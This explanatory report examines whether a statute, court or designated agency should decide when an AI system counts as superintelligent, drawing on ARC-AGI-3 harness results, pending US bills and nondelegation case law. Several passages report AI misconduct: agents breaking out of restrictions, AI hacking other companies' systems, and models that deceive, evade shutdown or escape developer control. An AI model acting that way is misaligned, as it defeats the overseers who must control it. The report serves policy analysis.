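# Letting an Agency or Expert Panel Decide When an AI System Is Superintelligent

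## Why a law might name a decision-maker instead of a threshold

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some campaigners and legislators want the law to stop them. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act at once rather than wait for another warning shot. Any such ban has to apply to particular systems, and it isn't obvious which systems are superintelligent. The law therefore needs either a decision-maker or a measurable threshold to determine whether the ban covers a model that a company is training.

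### Three designs

A law against superintelligence could define what it prohibits in any of the three usual ways, all of which appear in traffic law. It could set a number, as a speed limit does. It could use a phrase that a court interprets later, as courts do with "careless driving" after a crash. Or it could have a panel rule on each case, as a medical panel may rule that a particular driver is unfit to drive.

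California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers a model if the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. This is a compute threshold, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer chip performs. Crossing California's threshold triggers disclosure duties but does not halt training, though some treaty drafts would use a compute cap to stop training altogether. A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

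A verbal standard describes what is forbidden in words and leaves judges to work out what the words cover. The Senate bill summarised in *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Courts normally decide, one lawsuit at a time, what care requires and which harms a developer should have foreseen. A ban on superintelligence in this style would forbid anyone to build it, and a judge or jury would hear experts on whether the defendant had done so. But if supporters of a ban are right about the danger, a verdict on a finished system would come too late to be of much use.

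The remaining design names a body and lets it decide. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 US Senate bill, would establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes a new federal agency. Under such a law, the body makes a determination, which is an official ruling, with legal effect, on whether a particular system meets the legal description of superintelligence. Lawyers call this delegation because the legislature hands over a decision it could have made itself.

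### The five steps of a determination

A number applies itself, more or less. A determination needs a procedure, and the procedure has five steps.

1. Somebody opens a case. The law may oblige developers to report large training runs, or it may let the deciding body act on a complaint or on its own suspicion. A compute threshold can do good service here, because a wrong number at this point costs an unnecessary inquiry and not an unnecessary ban.
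2. The body obtains evidence. It needs the model itself, in order to test it, and the company's own test results and training records. Nearly all of this is in the hands of the company under examination.
3. The body makes a finding, which is the technical part of the ruling: what the system can do, and with what confidence the body believes it.
4. A halt decision follows, an order to stop training, deployment or use. The law may make the order automatic once the finding is in, or it may leave a separate choice to an official who weighs other things as well.
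5. A court reviews the result if the company objects. Judges do not usually rerun the tests. They ask whether the body kept within its powers, followed its procedure and had adequate grounds.

A weakness at one step undermines the steps after it. For example, an office with full power to make findings but no power to examine an unreleased model will have to base its findings on the developer's public statements.

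### What a puzzle test did to the idea of a fixed line

The standard argument for delegation is that a legislature sets a threshold once, while the technology keeps changing. In 2026, a test called ARC-AGI-3 provided an unusually clear example.

The test consists of small game worlds on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that makes the test, tested the worlds on members of the public to confirm that people can solve them all. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how each level is scored: the number of moves that a typical successful human needed is divided by the number that the machine needed, and the result is squared. If the human needed 10 moves, a machine that needs 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores (10/100)²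 = 1%. Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones, and the final score is the average over all the worlds.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what carries over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for the purpose. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

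| Model | Task set | Set-up | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | No harness | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Semi-private | Standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
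| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | ARC Prize |

Suppose Congress had passed a law in the spring of 2026 forbidding any system that scores 90% or more on ARC-AGI-3. The best model then scored 0.5%, so the limit would have seemed generous. By September, Astra would have been over the limit with one harness and under it with another. To prevent this, the drafters would have had to specify the harness, the reasoning setting, the task set and the limit on moves. The reasoning setting matters because Astra's scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness alone. The drafters would also have had to foresee a change of practice at the foundation, whose paper had said that official scores would use no harness. A compute threshold would not have distinguished the two results either, because they came from the same model with no extra training.

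If the law counted the best score under any set-up, it would classify a recording of human play as superintelligent. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human games, in order to show how little a score on them proves.

A competent deciding body could handle all this without much difficulty. It could order both runs and find out why they differ. It could consider that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product already retain reasoning in this way, according to OpenAI, so the higher score better reflects what customers have. And it could still conclude that perfect play on grid puzzles falls short of superintelligence. ARC Prize itself declines to call Astra even AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI across all kinds of tasks), because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

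The body would also have to consider companies' motives. OpenAI publicised its settings because it wanted the higher score. A company facing a ban would want the lower one, and choosing a different harness would be a simple way to get it. Laymen are easily misled by such scores. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two figures came from different harnesses, and the outlet's own launch coverage had printed it without mentioning the difference.

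### No agreed definition to write down

Researchers disagree about what a test ought to measure, and better drafting would not settle that, although it might fix the defects of one test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares prominent definitions of AGI. Google DeepMind's scheme grades how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. A definition from a group of 33 authors compares a system with a well-educated adult, using a psychometric theory of human abilities. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones argues that these are different quantities, not competing estimates of the same one, and that the field has no shared rule for choosing among them.

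Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under the definition that looks only at task performance, but failed under DeepMind's definition, the psychometric definition and Chollet's. Definitions based on replacing human labour could not be applied without labour-market evidence. The details deserve caution because he selected the definitions and did the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and the ARC scores among them are now badly out of date. Still, the results differ by definition, so a legislature that copies one of these definitions into a statute is taking a side in a dispute that specialists cannot settle.

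People working in policy have reached a similar position by a different route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry staff in the US Capitol. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, helped to fund the report. Participants thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate research and development, or operate by itself over long periods. To answer such questions, someone has to weigh a large amount of mixed evidence and form a judgement. If a law delegates that judgement, people will still disagree over definitions, but the decision-makers can hear both sides on an actual system and must give reasons.

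### The case against delegation

Developers have the most immediate complaint. They can calculate whether a model will cross a compute threshold before they spend anything on training, but they cannot calculate what a panel will decide, and the decision may come after they have spent a great deal. Worse, a body that is allowed to revise its criteria may do so with a particular model in view. One of Aguilera Briones's tests of a usable definition is that nobody can alter the threshold after the results are known. A deciding body could bind itself to change its criteria only for future systems, but it would then lose some of the flexibility it was created to provide.

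The democratic objection to delegation is that a ban on superintelligence would close off what its builders regard as the most valuable technology in history, so elected legislators should draw the line in public and answer for it. Delegation lets them vote for a ban and leave its meaning to others, who may define the term very differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, for now, the order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. If Congress enacted a definition that wide, a ban that relied on it would absurdly cover ordinary software along with the most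 advanced models. Congress wrote the existing definition, so elected legislators can draw a line badly too. The democratic argument is only that voters can then hold them to account.

A deciding body gives the industry more chances to lobby than a number in a statute does. Companies can fight over a number while the bill is pending, but after that they must persuade a majority to reopen the law. With a deciding body, they can lobby over every case, appointment and revision of the criteria, and most of these attract far less notice than a vote in Congress. Companies also have a strong reason to cultivate the people who set the operative definition because, as Aguilera Briones observes, those people also decide when the law's consequences begin, which affects company valuations and regulation. However, legislators can be lobbied too, and a bad number obtained by lobbying may stay in the statute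 for years.

Delegation is also slower. A fixed threshold applies on the day a developer crosses it, whereas a body has to open a case, gather evidence and deliberate. The ARC-AGI-3 figures, which help the case for delegation elsewhere, weaken it here. The best score went from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year, so a body that took a year over its inquiry would be ruling on a model that its maker had already replaced. The body might also never open an inquiry. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump's opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and an agency head whom he could fire at will would need some courage to open a case. A compute threshold is less exposed to this pressure, but not immune, because the prosecutors and inspectors who must enforce it also answer to superiors.

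Other critics oppose both a threshold and a designated decision-maker. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) called the prospect of superintelligence speculative and technically disputed. He feared that focusing on it would draw attention away from present harms, move decisions into security forums where civil society is absent, and justify measures with certain costs and uncertain benefits. His example was a government licence for training advanced systems, which would burden small firms and open-source developers much more than large companies.

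Part of O'Shaughnessy's argument is now weaker. He relied on AI systems being unable to cope with unfamiliar events, but ARC Prize has since found that GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than its human baseline on 96% of the levels of a test built out of unfamiliar situations. His point about costs does not depend on what AI systems can do. It applies fairly strongly to delegation, because an agency set up to watch for superintelligence will cost money and impose duties whether or not superintelligence ever appears.

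The Federation of American Scientists reports that some people still consider AGI too incoherent an idea, or too distant a prospect, to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. If the idea is incoherent, a panel of experts can't apply it any better than a judge can, and delegating the decision only hides the difficulty. Most participants at the Capitol meeting instead saw the uncertainty as a reason for the government to begin planning early. Participants also wanted policymakers to define advanced AI by particular abilities, such as automating research and development. They were not drafting a ban, but a law could take the same approach and have the deciding body look for those abilities instead of intelligence in general.

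## Who would decide under the bills before the US Congress

Members of Congress have introduced five bills since 2024 that would give a federal official some power over the most advanced AI systems. The bills divide that power among the Departments of Commerce, Energy, and Homeland Security and a Department of Artificial Intelligence that does not yet exist. Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid superintelligence itself. Under the other four, an official would either deal with dangerous systems, whether or not they are superintelligent, or report to Congress and wait for it to act.

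### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced this bill in September 2026. Under their definition, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The second is that it could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

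The sponsors narrowed the first part of the definition shortly before they introduced the bill. In the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, that part required a system only to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A system that equals people at nearly everything and surpasses them at little would have met that wording, but it does not meet the bill's.

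Somebody would have to list and count the domains to apply "most domains", even though the phrase looks more exact than "a broad range". If the list has 20 domains and a system beats people in 11, it is superintelligent. If the drafters had divided one of the other nine domains into four, the same system would beat people in only 11 of 23, and its maker could keep training it. The second part of the definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can directly test whether a system could overthrow a government. An examiner would have to infer that from lesser abilities such as hacking, planning and deception.

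The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. HK01's Chinese-language report from Hong Kong, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

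Most of the early cases would probably arise under this clause. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announcing the bill, the sponsors say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. If so, the new department could find a precursor characteristic in existing models on its first day, without considering whether any of them is superintelligent. But it would have to decide how strong a characteristic must be to count. Chatbots can already deceive people to some extent, and a ban on every model that can do so would cover much more than the sponsors seem to intend. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

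A secretary appointed by the president would run the department, according to HK01. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice, but the sponsors' summary gives the board no vote or veto. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. Sanders and Casar also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

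All this suggests that the secretary would decide, but the sponsors do not say so in their summary. They give the department the task of "enforcing a prohibition", which fits two quite different arrangements.

In one arrangement, the department rules that a system is superintelligent and orders the developer to stop, and disobeying the order is the crime. A criminal court then decides little more than whether the defendant disobeyed. In the other, building superintelligence is itself the crime, so the prosecution would have to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that the system met the definition. The jurors, who would be laypeople, would count the domains themselves and would not be bound by the department's opinion.

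The penalties are severe enough to give defendants strong reason to dispute whether a system is superintelligent. Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that employees who break the law but do not make decisions could be barred from the industry for ten years. Companies could be forcibly dissolved and forfeit their assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

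Recklessness usually means that the defendant knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. A developer who ignored a formal warning from the department would find it hard to deny knowing of the risk. A developer who had received no warning could argue that he honestly believed his system was not superintelligent, and with a definition this loose a jury might well believe him. So even if a court had to decide the question afresh, an earlier determination by the department would be important evidence of what the developer knew.

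None of this would arise at first, because the bill begins with a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens of training data needs 6 × 3 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy those they had not yet released, and that the secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

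The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The secretary would thus make many smaller decisions about a system long before anyone had to decide whether it was superintelligent.

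### The FRONTIER Act

Six members of the House, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill defines 22 terms, but not superintelligence. Its emergency power depends on danger rather than intelligence, and the bill splits the work among a senior official, private inspectors and the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, to write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license inspectors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each developer with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the IVO could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. If it determined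 that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who alone could order a halt.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give experts outside government an advisory role. The Under Secretary would set up procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks. The panels would advise on which IVOs should receive or lose a licence, but the text gives them no role in judging a model.

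The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carries out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

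This test and the Sanders–Casar test would sort systems differently. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban a model that outperforms experts in most fields, even if it had obeyed every instruction so far. Under this test, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the same model only on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would need a written finding to that effect for anything more than a provisional order. Those who favour a ban would reply that any superintelligent system presents such a risk, because nobody could control it if it stopped obeying. That may be right, but a Secretary would have to accept the argument and defend it in court for a particular model, perhaps one that had never disobeyed.

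How hard that would be depends on how courts read the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of a catastrophe that is still years away. A foreseeable danger of disaster in five years would qualify, so "imminent" would add almost nothing. A developer's lawyers would argue that Congress must have meant the word to have some effect, and that an emergency power should be used only in emergencies. If the judges agreed, general arguments about superintelligence would not be enough, and the Secretary would need signs that something was about to go wrong.

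The IVOs would apply a looser test in their routine assessments. They would ask whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. The test allows more risk when a model's anticipated benefits are larger, and the developers of superintelligence expect it to be extremely valuable.

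An emergency order could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use. Covering internal use is important because a company may run its strongest model privately for months. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary determination. A final order would require the written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

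These time limits work for faults that a company can repair but are poorly suited to superintelligence, because a system that is too capable to control will not become less capable in three months. Keeping it switched off for ten years would take about 40 consecutive findings, and the halt would end if any Secretary declined to make one.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, has criticised the bill, saying the government's tools come too late. The procedure partly supports this. The 72-hour period starts when the IVO reaches its conclusion, not when the danger arises, and the IVO may depend on the developer to notice a problem. Sanders' office observes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions, a breach that became public in July 2026. An IVO with permanent access to the records might have noticed sooner.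 But the bill has no general requirement that developers get the government's permission before training or release, so the Secretary would usually become involved after a model existed.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold by regulation, and would have to consider doing so every two years, but the text gives no power to lower it. This omission is strange because the same clause requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same ability from less computation. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it until Congress amended the law.

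### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, dates from the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance was introduced* gives the bill's official purpose as requiring certain entities to maintain a technical capability to shut down certain technology. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and give new authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through a director in that department.

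A duty to maintain a reliable means of stopping a system doesn't settle whether the system is superintelligent, but it would be useful under any of the other bills, since an order to stop a system achieves little if the company can't carry it out. However, the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act may conflict. Rep. Trahan's office describes the Commerce Secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act as the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a developer could argue that the Homeland Security Secretary had no power to order a shutdown on those grounds.

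### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were more cautious about delegating in S. 2938, their 2025 bill. The Energy Department would test advanced AI systems and report on them, and Congress would decide what to do.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to start an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, "scheming behavior", weaponisation by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, it would use standardised and classified tests, sophisticated jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules),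 and independent assessments where feasible. Developers would have to cooperate and hand over a model's weights on request. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The programme would also help Congress to evaluate the risks of superintelligence and would propose options for government oversight. It would not itself declare a system superintelligent and shut it down. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

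This bill answers the democratic objection to delegation better than any of the others, because elected members would have to vote on what the testers found. But the process would be slow. Models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to doing well on it in about half a year, and Congress seldom passes a contested law that quickly. The bill also doesn't cover what may be the most dangerous case, in which a company keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one. That would not count as deployment, which the text on Congress.wiki defines as releasing a system, selling it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody.

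The idea has a second sponsor in Sen. Blackburn, whose office has published a summary of a much broader bill that would establish an Energy Department programme with the same name and much the same purpose.

### The 2024 bill

An earlier bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616), would have created an office in the Commerce Department with 90 days to review a model before release and the power to block its deployment. The office could have used that power only against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Loss of control would not have been grounds for blocking a model unless the model also posed one of those risks.

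The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Later bills added loss of control. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department study it among other incidents, and the FRONTIER Act includes evading a developer's control as one of its three kinds of catastrophe.

### The bills side by side

| Bill | Who decides | Test | Expert advice | Power to stop work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538), 2026 | Secretary of a new AI department, or possibly a criminal court | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Advisory board | Permanent ban; pause from 10²⁵ operations; orders to disconnect, modify or disable | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it |
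| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed IVOs refer cases; panels advise on licences | Orders of 45 and 90 days, renewable | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | – | – | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | Congress, after Energy Department tests | Likelihood of adverse AI incidents | Independent assessors where feasible | No permanent halt without a further law | Introduced in 2025 |
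| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), 2024 | Office in the Commerce Department | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | – | Could block deployment | Lapsed in January 2025 |

Three of the four recent bills give the decisive power to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can ordinarily dismiss at will. None of the four lets a scientific panel make a binding finding.

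### Objections and prospects

Opponents of a ban mostly argue that if American companies must stop, Chinese companies will not, and the United States will lose its lead without making anybody safer. Casar has acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He and Sanders would make such agreements a goal of American policy, but their pause would start at once, without waiting for China. The objection is therefore strongest against the pause, which would stop a great deal of ordinary commercial development. It is weaker against the ban on superintelligence itself, because being the first to build such a system brings little advantage if nobody can control it.

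Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), however, reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group.

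The same article described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House version, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1". The companion bills were still in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

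Every bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, despite the change of majority, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Sanders intends to do so, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The FRONTIER Act may have a better chance of attracting votes from both parties, since it already has sponsors from both. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members also asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

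President Trump would still have to sign any bill Congress passes. His administration prefers the voluntary arrangement he created by executive order in June 2026, under which developers share models with the government before release. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, and the Sanders–Casar charter is roughly that kind of license. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both chambers, and therefore many Republican votes.

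## How far the law lets an agency or panel make this decision

If Congress passed one of these bills, the first company ordered to stop would probably sue. It could argue that Congress had no right to delegate the decision, that Congress had not delegated it, or that the wrong person had made it. American courts have a separate line of cases on each argument. The European Union has its own rule about how much discretion an agency may hold.

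### How much guidance Congress has to give

The US Constitution gives Congress the federal power to legislate, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from passing that power on. Applied strictly, the doctrine would make modern government unworkable, because nearly every statute leaves some decisions to the officials who carry it out. Since 1928, courts have therefore asked only whether Congress has given those officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. If it has, courts treat the officials as executing the law rather than making it.

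The Supreme Court has found an intelligible principle missing in only two statutes, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without indicating when or why he should. The other let him approve codes of competition for entire industries, with little to guide him beyond a general wish to revive the economy. The Court has upheld many other vague statutes, including powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a power to ban new drugs temporarily.

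The Supreme Court rejected the most recent major challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage of revenue that telecommunications companies must pay into the fund. The statute sets no maximum and requires only that the fund be "sufficient". The challengers argued that Congress had to set a number. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a number is neither necessary nor enough, because a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would include a number without restraining the agency, whereas "sufficient" forbids it to collect more than the subsidies need.

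The Constitution does not require Congress to define superintelligence by a compute threshold. A definition in words can satisfy the nondelegation doctrine if it really limits the agency.

The ruling also helps with definitions that go out of date. Congress had described the subsidised service as "an evolving level" of telecommunications, which the FCC would redefine as technology advanced. The challengers argued that this let the FCC rewrite its own powers. The majority disagreed because the criteria stayed the same: the service had to be essential to education, health or safety, affordable, and already in use by most residential customers. If Congress had promised everyone a landline instead, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. A law on superintelligence could likewise specify which abilities to test for and let the agency replace its tests as they became too easy for new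 models.

Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one. An order against a single model might count as fairly narrow, unlike an order against all frontier training. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that lower courts may develop this idea of proportionality further, so drafters should not assume that a phrase as loose as "public interest" would be enough for AI.

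### Why an old statute would not do

Another commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the Court was lenient because it had already curbed the agencies by other means. One of these is the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear statutory language when officials claim a power of great economic and political significance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the Supreme Court refused to read this as authority to force the whole country away from coal. In other cases, the Court refused to read a workplace safety law as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, or a power to "waive or modify" financial aid rules as authorizing the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt.

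A president who wanted to halt AI without waiting for Congress would have to stretch an existing statute in much the same way. The obvious candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" importation, among other things. President Trump used it to impose tariffs that raised more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs.

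The government had argued that judges should read an emergency statute broadly because it is meant to let the president deal with the unforeseen. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this, partly because emergencies are a convenient pretext for taking power from Congress. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of his opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough to decide the case. The Regulatory Review therefore considers the doctrine weaker than before.

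That is a reasonable view of the doctrine, but it does little to help a president who relies on an old statute. Three justices would require clear language in the statute, and three more have shown that they can reach the same result without the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh's principal dissent argued for an exception in foreign affairs, which would hardly cover an American company training a model at home.

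The tariff ruling would not by itself settle a case about AI, because much of it rests on the difference between regulating and taxing, and a halt is not a tax. The 1977 act also lists "prevent or prohibit" among the president's powers, which fits a halt quite well. But the act covers only dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat must come largely from abroad. A president might be able to use it to block a foreign investor's training run. Stopping a domestic company that uses its own chips would be much harder. Roberts also treated the lack of any earlier president's use of the act for tariffs as evidence that it did not authorize them.

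A new statute avoids the difficulty by granting the power explicitly, because the doctrine requires only that Congress delegate clearly. According to Roberts, clear grants of tariff power cap the rate at 15% or 50%, may expire after 150 days, and often require an investigation, hearings and published findings. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power follows this pattern closely, with a written finding and orders of 45 and 90 days. Those limits would make the power easier to defend in court.

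### What judges decide for themselves

Even when Congress has clearly granted a power, someone has to decide what the law's terms mean, for example how to count "most domains" in the Sanders–Casar bill. From 1984 to 2024, under the Chevron doctrine, judges usually accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently.

The Supreme Court abolished that rule in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. The agency's view does not bind them, but they may learn from it, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since.

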